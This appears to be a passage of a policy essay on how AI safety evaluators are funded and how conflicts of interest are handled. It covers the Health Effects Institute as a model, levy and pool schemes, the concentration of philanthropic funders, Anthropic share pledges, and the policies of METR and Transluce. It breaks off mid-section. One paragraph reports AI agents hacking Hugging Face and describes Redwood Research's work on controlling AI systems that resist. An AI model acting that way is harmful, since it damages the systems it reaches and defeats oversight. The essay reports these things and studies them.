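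The Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists 19 vehicle and engine makers among its sponsors. They share an interest, so for most purposes they count as one sponsor. The pool is unusual because the other main sponsor regulates these companies.

The institute also keeps its sponsors out of the choice of researchers. The EPA's grant record, as copied by HigherGov, a database of government awards, describes the process. A Research Committee invites proposals, selects the studies and oversees them, while the board gives final approval for the funding. When a study is finished, a separate Review Committee writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses, which the institute publishes with the report. This separation helps because people who picked a study have some stake in its success. In 2025 the two committees had no members in common, and nearly all of the members held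 university posts. The institute also commits to publishing a report on every study it funds, which makes it harder for a sponsor to suppress one.

Sponsors have more influence over which questions the institute studies. According to the grant record, its projects address needs "identified by HEI's public and private sponsors" in a five-year plan. It would probably be hard to get a subject into the plan if neither the EPA nor the carmakers wanted it studied.

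The board oversees all of this. Its chair, Richard Meserve, formerly headed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and most of the other ten directors are current or retired academics. None of the directors is listed as holding a post at a vehicle maker or the EPA. The annual report does not explain who appoints the directors. This omission is important because whoever appoints them can eventually change the committees too.

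### Checking the Six Cities study

The institute's best-known work concerns fine particles, tiny specks of pollution from engines, power stations and other sources. In 1997 the government set air quality standards that relied on two studies linking the particles to early death, the Harvard Six Cities Study and one by the American Cancer Society. Lawmakers and industry groups questioned whether the studies were reliable. The institute organized an independent reanalysis that protected the privacy of the people in the studies, and in 2000 it reported that the original findings held up.

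This was unwelcome news for companies whose engines emit fine particles, but the institute survived it, and the industry was still funding the institute 25 years later. However, the result pleased the institute's other sponsor, the EPA, which had already based its standards on the two studies. A reanalysis that undermined those standards would have been a harder test of the institute's independence from the EPA.

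Some of the Health Effects Institute's findings complicate matters for regulators. In 2025 it published a study, led by Perry Hystad of Oregon State University, which found that local measures against traffic congestion had apparently done little to prevent poor birth outcomes, while national limits on tailpipe emissions had probably helped. No experiment like the one in Gujarat has measured how much the institute's pooled funding changed its findings. That would require a comparison with similar studies that only one side had paid for.

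### Money in 2025 and 2026

The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Sponsors* page describes its funding as typically balanced between the EPA and the vehicle industry. The accounts for the year to June 2025 are less even:

| Source of income | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for the main air pollution program | $4.3 million | $2.2 million |
| EPA contracts for energy research | $2.4 million | $5.1 million |
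| Industry contributions | $5.3 million | $5.3 million |
| All income | $13.0 million | $13.3 million |

The EPA supplied more than half of the total in the second year, but its money had shifted toward energy research, much of which concerns pollution from oil and gas wells. If most of the industry money went to the main program, industry paid more than twice as much for that program as the EPA did.

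In September 2025 the EPA awarded the institute a new $15 million grant, which runs until August 2030. Spread evenly, that is $3 million a year, more than the EPA's grants brought in during the year to June 2025 but less than the year before. The grant's official goals, in HigherGov's copy, include restoring "American energy dominance" and bringing back auto jobs. The committees still choose the studies, but the balance depends on the two main sponsors wanting different things, and an agency with those goals may be a weaker counterweight to carmakers than one concerned only with clean air.

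The institute also has small reserves. In the year to June 2025 it spent $2.5 million more than it received, and it ended the year with $2.1 million in net assets free of donors' restrictions, enough for about seven weeks of spending. At RAND, Frank Stanton had wanted reserves that would cover a full year's costs.

### Who else could pay an AI evaluator?

AI evaluators currently depend on a mixture of philanthropy and payments from the companies they examine, although some limit the money they will accept. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that competition for these companies' contracts could turn evaluation into rubber-stamping. They list four other possible sources of funding, which could be combined: insurers, a pool run by a regulator, businesses that use AI systems in high-stakes or regulated work, and a levy on the whole industry.

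Insurers have an interest in accuracy because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But they care about the claims they might have to pay. An insurer would lose much less than everyone else from a disaster that was too large for any policy to cover or that its policies excluded. An AI company could also shop for a lenient insurer instead of a lenient evaluator.

Of the four, a pool run by a regulator is closest to the Gujarat scheme. The company no longer chooses its examiner, and a regulator that acts on the reports has a reason to want accurate ones. But the regulator becomes the new sponsor, and a government that badly wants its AI companies to beat foreign rivals may not welcome a report that would delay a new model.

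Customers may want candor more consistently, at least about whether a product works. Duflo and colleagues cite some evidence from credit ratings. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by the companies it rates with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by companies had more business at stake. But a hospital that buys an AI system mostly wants to know about errors that would hurt its own patients. It has less reason to pay for a test of whether the model could help someone make a weapon, and every customer would prefer that another customer paid for that test.

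An industry levy spreads the cost so that no company pays its own evaluator. Either an industry body or an independent organization could run it. But even though AI companies compete, they may all prefer lenient evaluations, and a body they controlled could set easy terms for everyone.

Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but they do not yet recommend any of these models. They say there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work, and they call for more research. Several coauthors work for evaluators and so stand to gain from more funding for the field, which makes their caution about payment models more credible.

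### A levy on AI companies

An example with invented numbers shows how a levy might work. Suppose four AI companies have annual revenues of $50 billion, $30 billion, $15 billion and $5 billion, and the law makes each pay 0.05 percent into a pool. An independent administrator uses the money to buy three evaluations of each company a year at a flat fee. It draws the evaluators by lot and has a second evaluator repeat a quarter of the work. The levy has to satisfy

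*tR* = *nf*(1 + *q*) + *a*,

where *t* is the rate, *R* the companies' combined revenue, *n* the number of evaluations, *f* the fee, *q* the share that a second evaluator repeats and *a* the cost of running the scheme. With a fee of $3 million, the 12 evaluations cost $36 million and the three repeats cost $9 million. The pool collects $50 million, which leaves $5 million for administration.

Half of the money comes from the largest company. If the pool were voluntary, that company could halve it by leaving, and the evaluators would know this. A compulsory levy removes that threat and makes a company pay the same amount whatever the evaluators find.

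Paying for accuracy as Gujarat did would give the most accurate half of the evaluators $3.5 million per evaluation, the next quarter about $2.7 million and the rest about $2.3 million. Rechecks would also have to deter favors outside the pool. Suppose a company can offer an evaluator a favor worth *B*, such as a consulting contract, for a softer report, and an evaluator who gets caught loses *L*. If the chance of a recheck is *q* and a recheck always exposes a softened report, the evaluator gains by cheating whenever *B* is greater than the expected loss, *qL*. With *q* at a quarter and *L* equal to one $3 million fee, any favor worth more than $750,000 would make cheating worthwhile.

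A frontier AI company could easily offer more than that, perhaps by giving one of the evaluator's staff a well-paid job. The pool would need more rechecks or heavier penalties, such as a long ban. Brundage and colleagues also recommend waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and evaluators in either direction.

### What Gujarat had

Before the reform, auditors in Gujarat were making up numbers on a large scale. AI evaluators may have subtler faults, such as testing too gently or wording a conclusion too kindly, so a pool might improve their work much less. A pool for AI evaluation would also be harder to run, because Gujarat had a regulator, a measurable quantity and enough qualified auditors.

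The regulator could enforce the audits. A plant that failed to submit one risked losing its water and electricity, and the regulator had cut off utilities at about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment. Even so, about 30 percent of the plants filed no audit in a given year, under either system. AI companies, by contrast, mostly take part in outside evaluations by choice. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to get independent evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators, but companies can decline to sign it, as Meta did.

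An AI regulator would have to secure evaluators' access to models as well as their funding. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators may soften their findings because they need the company's cooperation to test its next model. An evaluator paid entirely from a pool would still feel this pressure unless the company were required to give it access. Some companies have promised outside evaluators deeper access, but a company that can withdraw its promise still has leverage over them.

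A pollution reading is a number that can be compared with a legal limit. A second team can repeat the reading at the same chimney ten days later, and an auditor whose numbers are consistently lower has to explain the difference. AI evaluations are harder to check, because two honest evaluators can disagree about whether a model is dangerous if they chose different tasks or one tried harder. According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators also differ over what counts as a dangerous ability, and companies sometimes update a model during a test.

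Rechecks would be fairer if evaluators registered their methods and the exact model version beforehand. A new pool could also begin with narrow claims that a second team can retest, such as whether a safeguard blocks a fixed set of harmful requests. The pool should not tie pay to accuracy on broader questions until evaluators agree on how to measure that accuracy. Otherwise, evaluators will learn to give the answer they expect from the second team.

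Qualified people may be scarcer than money. If each evaluation in the example occupied six people for a year, the 12 evaluations and three repeats would need 90 people. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI, in a handful of nonprofits and government institutes. Many of these organizations specialize. Apollo Research, for example, mainly tests for deception, and SecureBio for biological risks. If only one evaluator can run a particular test, the administrator has no other evaluator to draw or to repeat the work.

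Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, with more capacity than the pool could use. It also had engineering colleges that could do the rechecks without competing for the same audits. A levy might build up a similar supply, since steady fees would let new evaluators hire and train staff. In the meantime, an administrator could assign an evaluator to the same company for several years, so that it would not have to learn a new company's systems each time. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for financial auditors, who need time to understand a client's books. But an evaluator that spends years with a company may grow close to its staff, even if the company never pays it.

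## Philanthropic funders of AI safety

Without a levy or a regulator's pool to fund them, AI evaluators and other safety researchers depend heavily on philanthropy. Donations let them examine AI companies without needing those companies' fees. But one organization supplies more than half of the money, and much of the new donations will probably come from people who own shares in the companies being studied.

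### Who gives

Manifund, a platform for small grants, last updated its list of AI safety funders on November 1, 2026. Its figures are as follows:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI |
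| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Adviser to major donors |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Swiss nonprofit that also invests in companies |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | Pools money from more than a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Funded by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Moskovitz |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $45 million | Runs grant rounds for several donors |
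| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million | Pooled fund for urgent gaps |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| Four smaller funders | $7 million | $33 million | Includes Manifund itself |
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion | |

Many of these numbers are guesses. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalizing $130 million in grants to make society more resilient to AI, but by November it had not published a list of them. Longview's $200 million was a target in recruitment material that it has since taken down. Coefficient Giving's billion is for catastrophic risks in general, so some of it may go to other dangers, such as pandemics. Some money also appears twice, for instance when Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, a training organization that makes its own grants.

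The table leaves out most corporate gifts. Nvidia has promised computing power worth $250 million over five years for research in Britain on the safety and security of AI agents. The Frontier Model Forum's fund has named no new grantees in 2026 and seems to be winding down.

### The effective number of funders

A list of thirteen funders can give a false impression of variety if one of them provides most of the money. Economists measure concentration by squaring each participant's share and adding up the squares. The inverse of that sum gives an effective number of funders:

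*N* = 1 / Σ*s*ᵢ²,

where *s*ᵢ is funder *i*'s share of the total. Ten equal funders give an *N* of 10. If one funder gives nearly everything, *N* is close to 1, however many others there are.

In 2025 Coefficient Giving supplied 72 percent of the money in the table. The square of 0.72 is 0.52, and the squares of all the other shares add about 0.02, so *N* was 1.8, the equivalent of fewer than two equal funders. Coefficient Giving's share is expected to fall to 54 percent in 2026, which would make the sum of the squares 0.33 and raise *N* to 3.0.

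Small changes in the guesses move these results a good deal. If only $600 million of Coefficient Giving's billion goes to AI, *N* for 2026 rises to 4.3. If the OpenAI Foundation gives only the $130 million it has described, *N* falls to 2.8. But Coefficient Giving's share has very likely fallen, even though the organization is giving much more.

Some of the funders also share donors. Moskovitz supplied $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026 and planned to put about $5 million into Lightcone Commons' first round. Tallinn offered Lightcone $10 million if others matched it. Counting these sums by donor instead of by fund, and treating all of Coefficient Giving's money as Moskovitz's, lowers *N* only slightly, to 2.9.

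Funders' shared interests matter more than their shared donors, as with the carmakers that support the Health Effects Institute. Several AI safety funders have had a financial interest in Anthropic. Tallinn led the company's $124 million investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the organization now called Macroscopic took part. The funders connected to these investors, together with the OpenAI Foundation, account for 77 percent of the funding expected for 2026.

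That percentage overstates the problem, because a funder can have bought shares in Anthropic without depending on them. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, and he and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Associated Press). Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in for-profit AI companies to advance its goals. In October 2026, it announced that it now donates these shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that it has no financial interest in companies that its policy grants might affect.

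New donors whose wealth is in AI shares might add little to the field's diversity. Suppose Anthropic shareholders gave AI safety another $1 billion a year through ten new funds of $100 million each, and everyone else gave what Manifund expects for 2026. *N* would rise from 3.0 to 6.6 if the ten funds were counted separately, but only to 3.8 if they were counted as one funder because they all own the same shares. If the OpenAI Foundation were also counted as part of that funder, *N* would be 3.1.

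The right count depends on the research. Anthropic and OpenAI are rivals, and an Anthropic shareholder might happily pay for a study that embarrassed OpenAI. But shareholders in both companies would lose money if governments stopped companies from training more powerful models, so the lowest count is the most realistic for research on whether governments should do that.

### Coefficient Giving looks for other donors

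Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, acknowledged in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it held a "concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy and that other donors could correct its blind spots. For example, it said it had been slow to see that advances in AI were making technical safety research more valuable, and was glad that the much smaller AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been paying for some of that work in the meantime.

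It also gave practical reasons for wanting other funders. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, declines some grants that Coefficient Giving's staff would like to make, including some to conservative policy groups. A group that works on European policy gains credibility from having European funders. This second reason is mostly about how much influence funders appear to have.

According to Coefficient Giving, many of its main grantees want to get only a minority of their money from any single source. Such a limit creates an unofficial matching offer. If a grantee will take at most a share *m* of its budget from Coefficient Giving, each dollar from someone else allows it to accept up to

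*m* / (1 − *m*)

dollars more from Coefficient Giving. With a limit of one half, an outside dollar unlocks another dollar, which is roughly the rate that Coefficient Giving mentions. It has sometimes offered formal one-to-one matches as well, to encourage grantees to find other donors.

A group that limits Coefficient Giving to half of its funding depends less on its main funder, but losing a smaller donor hurts it more. If the group is at the limit and loses $1 million from an outside donor, it must also give up $1 million from Coefficient Giving or break its own rule.

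GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Coefficient Giving grew, has a stricter limit. Money from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures can cover no more than 20 percent of its operating expenses (GiveWell 2017). The limit does not apply to the money they give to charities GiveWell recommends, and Pollard reports that Coefficient Giving, GiveWell's largest supporter, raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July 2026. If the two funders withdrew, the limit would help GiveWell keep its staff, but GiveWell would have far less money to direct to charities.

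A new donor also helps less if it relies on an existing donor's judgment. Coefficient Giving advises more than 20 people who give significant amounts to AI safety. Across all its causes, it directed over $200 million in 2025 from donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz, Tuna said in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. These donors make Coefficient Giving less dependent on one couple's fortune. But when Coefficient Giving turns down an applicant, the donors it advises may do the same. Donors who follow the largest funder's recommendations could reinforce its mistakes, much as the public funder in Holman and Bruner's simulation reinforced the drug company's influence.

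Some donors instead spread decisions among many people. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gets its money from two people, but about 40 others can each approve quick grants from a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. A formula based on money alone would not capture these differences in who decides. The donors still choose who gets a budget, and they can refuse to pay. In October 2026 the fund withdrew its recommendation to fund a researcher because of public statements it found objectionable.

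### One large funder or several

Should new donors help Coefficient Giving double in size or create a second funder as large as it is now? The field would have the same amount of money either way.

When nobody else could replace the main funder's grant, one program officer's uncertain judgment can decide whether an organization survives. The organization's leaders know this and may consider what the funder will think before they choose a project. This self-censorship can happen even if the funder would have welcomed the project. A second large funder gives organizations another possible source of funding and protects the field if the first is discredited or loses its money.

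Grants of different sizes also call for different kinds of funder. Someone with a new idea may need $100,000 within weeks, while a grant of $100 million requires months of checking. An organization that tries to make both kinds of grant will probably do one badly. Smaller donors who copy it will also adopt its judgment about which subjects deserve attention.

One serious objection is that good grantmakers are scarce. By Manifund's estimates, the funders in the table employ the equivalent of about 140 people on AI safety, more than half of them at Coefficient Giving. That is one person for every $13 million of funding expected in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation has publicly named only three people on its AI resilience team. A new foundation would have trouble hiring experienced staff without taking them from existing ones, as the OpenAI Foundation has already begun to do. In July 2026 it hired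 Michael Belinsky, who had led Schmidt Sciences' AI safety program. It also hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving to run its work on AI and disease.

Funders that hire from the same small group may also end up with the same opinions. The head of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, for example, sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' safety program. A second funder would broaden the range of research more if it hired from outside this group, perhaps people who had managed grants in medicine or foreign aid. They would take time to learn the subject and would probably make some poor grants while they did.

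Additional funders also make it more likely that somebody will back a harmful project, such as research that reveals how to misuse a model. Suppose each of *n* funders independently has a 5 percent chance of misjudging such a project and paying for it. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95^*n*.

If each funder independently has a 5 percent chance of making a dangerous grant, the chance that at least one will make it is 23 percent with five funders and 54 percent with fifteen. Funders can lower this risk by consulting each other before making a grant that might be dangerous, although if they agree about everything they are no longer independent.

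However, the same independence helps good projects that most funders would reject. If each funder has a 60 percent chance of rejecting a valuable but unpopular project, the chance that five independent funders all reject it is only 8 percent. So whether more funders are better depends partly on the kind of work. They are a clear gain for research that could offend a funder but could not hurt anyone. Research that might help someone build a weapon is safer if several people have to approve it.

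The strongest of these objections apply more to having dozens of new funders than to having three or four. There is little reason to make Coefficient Giving smaller, and it doesn't seem to want to dominate. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July 2026 that there was a lot of room for other organizations.

### The collapse of FTX

AI safety groups and other nonprofits lost a large funder in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had given through the FTX Foundation's Future Fund. He supported effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good for each dollar and that did much to establish AI safety as a field. He had also led Anthropic's investment round earlier that year. He later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

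Nonprofits had planned around Future Fund grants that never arrived. Grants they had already received were at risk too, because money from the fund was subject to clawbacks, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, a publication about AI.)

Clawbacks can quickly use up the kind of reserve that Frank Stanton wanted for RAND. For example, a nonprofit might spend $2 million a year, have $1 million saved, and get half of its income from a funder that fails. If its other donors stay and it cuts nothing, its savings will last a year. If it also has to return $600,000 of old grants, the savings will last less than five months.

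FTX's collapse tested whether grantees could survive the loss of a funder. It isn't evidence of whether they felt free to criticize FTX, because FTX did not withdraw its money over dislike of a grantee's research. Having several funders would have helped, as would asking where the money came from and whether it could be reclaimed. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare nonprofit, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Individual organizations may well have learned this, but three years after the collapse AI safety as a whole got 72 percent of its money from Coefficient Giving.

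Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, argued to Transformer that gifts from Anthropic's staff would be safer in one respect, because nobody would claw back donations of legitimately earned shares even if the whole AI industry crashed. But a crash could still destroy the value of shares that employees had promised but not yet given.

### Giving from Anthropic shares

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026. Before the sale, it had promised 5 percent of its stock to a new fund and encouraged its staff to donate theirs. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes where each promise stood a few days after trading began.

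| Source | Estimated value | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | The company owns the fund and has announced no timetable for grants |
| Shares pledged by employees | $23 billion at about $95 a share | Most holders cannot sell for up to 180 days |
| Anthropic's match for those shares | $53 billion at about $95 a share | Three shares for each one from longer-serving staff, one for one from newer staff |
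| Pledges by the seven founders | $112 billion at $83 a share | Not legally binding, and the founders can withdraw them |

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in the donation program. Many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some have put shares in donor-advised funds, accounts from which donors recommend grants to charities. These accounts have no annual payout requirement, so the money may take years to reach charities.

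The Anthropic employees' pledges and the company's match come to about $76 billion, but nobody knows how much of that will go to AI safety. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) lists gifts to traditional nonprofits, payments to particular groups of people and help for workers harmed by AI as examples of what the fund might do. The company also ruled out using the fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political gifts. Employees may prefer to give to global health or animal welfare. Still, even a small share would transform the field. One percent would be $760 million, more than all the funders in Manifund's table combined gave in 2025.

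The Public Benefit Fund and the employees' donations raise different problems. Anthropic owns the fund, so a researcher who takes its money is in effect sponsored by Anthropic. Employees, however, can disagree with Anthropic and with each other. Smith (2026) asked Berger in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* how much Coefficient Giving would grow. Berger said he had no idea, because Anthropic's donors are individuals. He also denied that Coefficient Giving was the "Anthropic Foundation", though it has close ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

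These donors all gain or lose with Anthropic's share price, however independent-minded they are. Canelakes calculates that the company fund, the employees' pledges and the match were together worth about $144 billion on November 23, down $12 billion in a few days. If a report on a danger in Anthropic's models lowered the share price by 1 percent, the total would fall by $1.4 billion, about two and a half times what AI safety received in 2025.

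A crash would also hurt the recipients. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that a fall in AI companies' value would cut the budget for examining them, possibly just when the need had become more obvious. Safety research would benefit from the industry's growth, but a research group can't easily hire people in a boom, dismiss them in a crash and hire them back a year later. Employees could solve much of this by selling their shares once the restrictions end and diversifying the investments in their charitable accounts. They would then have less to lose from an unwelcome report, though they might still feel loyal to their colleagues.

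Redwood Research, the nonprofit in TNW's headline, studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to resist. Coefficient Giving granted it about $36 million in November 2025. In July 2026, after a group of AI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in Redwood and the evaluator METR to help analyze the attack. Berger told Smith that this kind of expertise "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Coefficient Giving's grant let Redwood examine OpenAI's conduct without depending on income from OpenAI to survive. Redwood would have been in a weaker position if its main donors had been OpenAI shareholders.

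### Will these donors fund Anthropic's critics?

Donors who work in AI could leave the industry's critics short of money without meaning to. Several thousand Anthropic employees might each give to the groups they find most sensible. Most of them joined because they believed that a careful company should build advanced AI, so they will probably favor evaluators and technical researchers over people who think the company should stop. If the first group grows tenfold while the second stays the same size, the field will have moved toward Anthropic's view of the problem, even if no donor tried to protect the company and no grantee changed its mind. The makers of heart drugs had a similar effect on cardiology, although they chose their researchers deliberately.

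Transformer reports several signs that this might happen. Karnofsky, who led the latest revision of Anthropic's safety policy, has written that many employees are socially part of the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims. He has also argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down. According to Transformer, groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, are unlikely to receive much of the money. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund PauseAI because the foundation serves Anthropic's interests.

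Elmore's accusation is hard to assess, since a funder could also turn PauseAI down because it thinks a pause is a bad idea or the group's methods do not work. Coefficient Giving makes most of its grants from a Facebook fortune and has given up its financial interest in AI companies, so money is a less likely explanation in its case than shared opinions and friendships.

Tallinn is a good counterexample. He led Anthropic's first large investment round, yet his grant priorities include speed limits on AI development, laws that make companies liable for harm, and off-switches. Owning part of a frontier AI company evidently does not prevent a donor from funding efforts to restrict it. But Tallinn was worried about AI long before Anthropic existed, and as an investor he doesn't work alongside its employees.

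Another reply is that evaluators and technical researchers can hurt Anthropic more than campaigners can. A careful test showing that a new model is dangerous could delay a product, while a protest probably would not. If employees mainly fund good evaluators, they may be paying for the most effective criticism. This argument holds only if the evaluators remain free to publish such a result, which is one reason some organizations refuse industry money. METR takes none from AI companies or their executives, and Astralis takes none from major AI companies or any of their employees.

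Researchers could test this prediction over the next few years by comparing the funding of groups that have called for binding limits on AI companies with the funding of groups of similar size and age that have not. If the prediction is right, donors who hold AI shares should favor the groups that haven't called for limits more than other donors do. If both kinds of donor favor those groups equally, the shares are probably not the cause. Most of the necessary records exist, because many AI safety funders publish their grants. But gifts from donor-advised funds can be anonymous, so the comparison may miss a lot of the new money.

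### RAND's AI research

Counting an organization's funders can also mislead when it works on many subjects. Coefficient Giving lists RAND among the policy institutes it has supported to study AI security. It describes work on enforcing rules through the computer chips that run AI, and on how thieves might steal a model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. RAND has had many clients since the 1960s, so losing one foundation would hardly threaten it, but its researchers on a particular subject may be much less secure.

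Suppose an institute has an income of $300 million from dozens of clients, including $10 million from one foundation for work on AI. That is about 3 percent of the institute's income but nearly all of its AI team's. If the team wrote a report that infuriated the foundation, the institute could publish it and carry on much as before, but the team might be out of work within a year. Something similar happened to the New York City-RAND Institute in the 1970s.

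Belonging to a large institute can still help such a team. The institute's managers have less reason to suppress an unwelcome report than the managers of a small nonprofit with the same donor, because most of their budget doesn't depend on that donor. They could also fund the team for a year with about 3 percent of the institute's income. But clients usually pay for work on their own problems, so the managers would need reserves or other unrestricted money, and they would have to decide that the AI team deserved it more than every other group that had just lost a sponsor.

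## Which money AI evaluators accept: METR and Transluce

METR and Transluce are American nonprofits that test frontier AI models and rely on donations. METR refuses gifts from employees of frontier AI companies, while Transluce accepts them and publishes the share of its revenue they supply, which was 38 percent in 2025. Neither took money from the companies themselves.

METR, whose name stands for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents. Transluce builds tools for examining how AI systems behave and uses them in its own evaluations. These are the main rules on METR's website and in Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, which Transluce last updated on November 3, 2026:

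| | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Money from AI companies | Has taken none | Allowed, including fees for evaluations, but it received none in 2025 |
| Gifts from AI company employees | Refuses them, and also gifts that an employee directs | Accepts them and publishes their share of revenue |
| Free use of AI models | Uses a "significant" amount | Allowed, with disclosure in the research that uses it |
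| Staff with conflicts of interest | Mitigates conflicts where possible | Always recuses anyone who works for the developer or has a significant financial interest in it |
| Disclosure in reports | Any conflict it has not mitigated | Relevant conflicts, including money from the developer, its immediate competitors or their employees |

### Gifts from employees

Anthropic employees gave Transluce 32 percent of its 2025 revenue and OpenAI employees gave 6 percent, all in unrestricted gifts. Transluce turns down any funding that would give a donor control over its reports or put a subject off limits. This policy rules out orders from donors, but an evaluator may still be cautious if it could lose almost a third of its income.

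How much this matters depends on the number of donors, which is not in the policy. If one Anthropic employee supplied the whole 32 percent, offending that person could cause a funding crisis. Fifty employees would be unlikely to stop donating at the same time, although a fall in Anthropic's share price would hurt them all.

The percentage could rise quickly, since many of Anthropic's staff will be free to sell or give away their shares in 2027. If their gifts to Transluce tripled and its other revenue stayed the same, those gifts would make up 59 percent of its revenue. Transluce's policy doesn't cap this percentage, while GiveWell lets its largest supporter cover no more than a fifth of its operating expenses.

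Transluce has evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a reader might wonder whether an evaluator with so many donors at Anthropic would be harder on Anthropic's main rival. For this reason, the policy requires Transluce to disclose money from a developer's competitors as well as from the developer. But the policy counts only people who worked for an AI company when they gave, so the 32 percent would not include someone who left Anthropic with valuable shares and donated a week later.

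With its ban, METR avoids relying on readers to correct for a bias, which the coin-jar experiments suggest they do badly. But the ban is expensive, because employees of AI companies may soon be among the field's largest donors and METR competes with those companies for staff. On its *Careers* page, METR promises base salaries competitive with those at the top AI labs.

Outsiders can't work out how much an evaluator depends on any donor without knowing both who its donors are and how much each gave. METR's website names many donors but not the amounts they gave, and Transluce's policy gives percentages without names. METR also treats some of this information as sensitive. Its post on protecting confidential information (METR, 2026) lists funding and relationships with AI companies among the subjects it sorts into six levels of secrecy, from public to closely restricted.

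### Free use of the companies' models

METR does accept valuable access to models and free tokens from AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all provided both. Tokens are the units in which companies measure and charge for the use of a model.

METR does not publish the value of the tokens, but a hypothetical example suggests the scale. If an evaluator's 40 researchers each used $500 worth of tokens a day, 250 days a year, the evaluator would need $5 million a year to buy the tokens itself. A company that supplied a large share of them would be an important sponsor, even if it gave no money.

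Free tokens for testing a company's own model are hard to object to. The evaluator cannot run the test without access, and if it paid, it would be sending donors' money to the company it was examining. But METR also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering, and other customers would have to buy tokens for such work. An evaluator could buy those tokens and accept free ones only for tests. If an angry company then withdrew the free tokens, it could disrupt an evaluation but would do less damage to the evaluator's other work.

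### Conflicts among the staff

Transluce requires its employees, board members and contractors to report potential conflicts of interest before they carry out or oversee an evaluation meant to inform the public. It recuses anyone who works for the developer or has a "significant financial interest" in it, including through a spouse or dependent. For lesser conflicts, it can choose recusal or closer supervision. Transluce itself owns no shares in AI developers.

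The rule is clear except that the policy does not define "significant". An employee with $20,000 of Anthropic shares might consider them trivial or be counting on them for a house deposit.

METR uses a broader test, which Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. Staff write down the full details of a potential conflict of interest and what the person involved did on the assessment. They then ask whether a reasonable person outside METR would have "materially less trust in the assessment" if METR published everything they wrote down.

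This test can catch conflicts nobody thought to list, such as a close friendship with the head of the team being examined. Its weakness is that METR's own staff have to imagine what the outsider would think, even though they know their colleague and probably consider the colleague honest. Insiders can misjudge this, as Dennis Blair did with his ties to the F-22.

METR could put the question to actual outsiders. It could show the same report to two randomly chosen groups of readers, include the details of the conflict in only one group's copy, and measure how much each group trusted the findings. Researchers have tested in much the same way how a drug trial's funding affects doctors' trust in it. For urgent work, a few people from unrelated fields could read the details and vote.

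### The AEF-1 standard

Both organizations helped create AEF-1, a common standard for independent evaluations that was largely written by evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations, published it on December 4, 2025. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the forum. METR contributed to the standard.

AEF-1 prohibits the company under evaluation from having organizational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy, and disclose potential conflicts relevant to each evaluation. A checklist includes questions about particular conflicts, such as whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor.

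Bak-Coleman (2026), who led the research on industry ties in social media studies, argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard is full of loopholes. Bak-Coleman imagines a man who starts an AI company with his sister, using their father's money. He gives her his shares and leaves to found an evaluator funded by their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, she offers to quadruple his salary if he comes back. He writes a favorable report and takes the job. No specific question on the checklist would reveal any of this.

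Several of the gaps have real examples:

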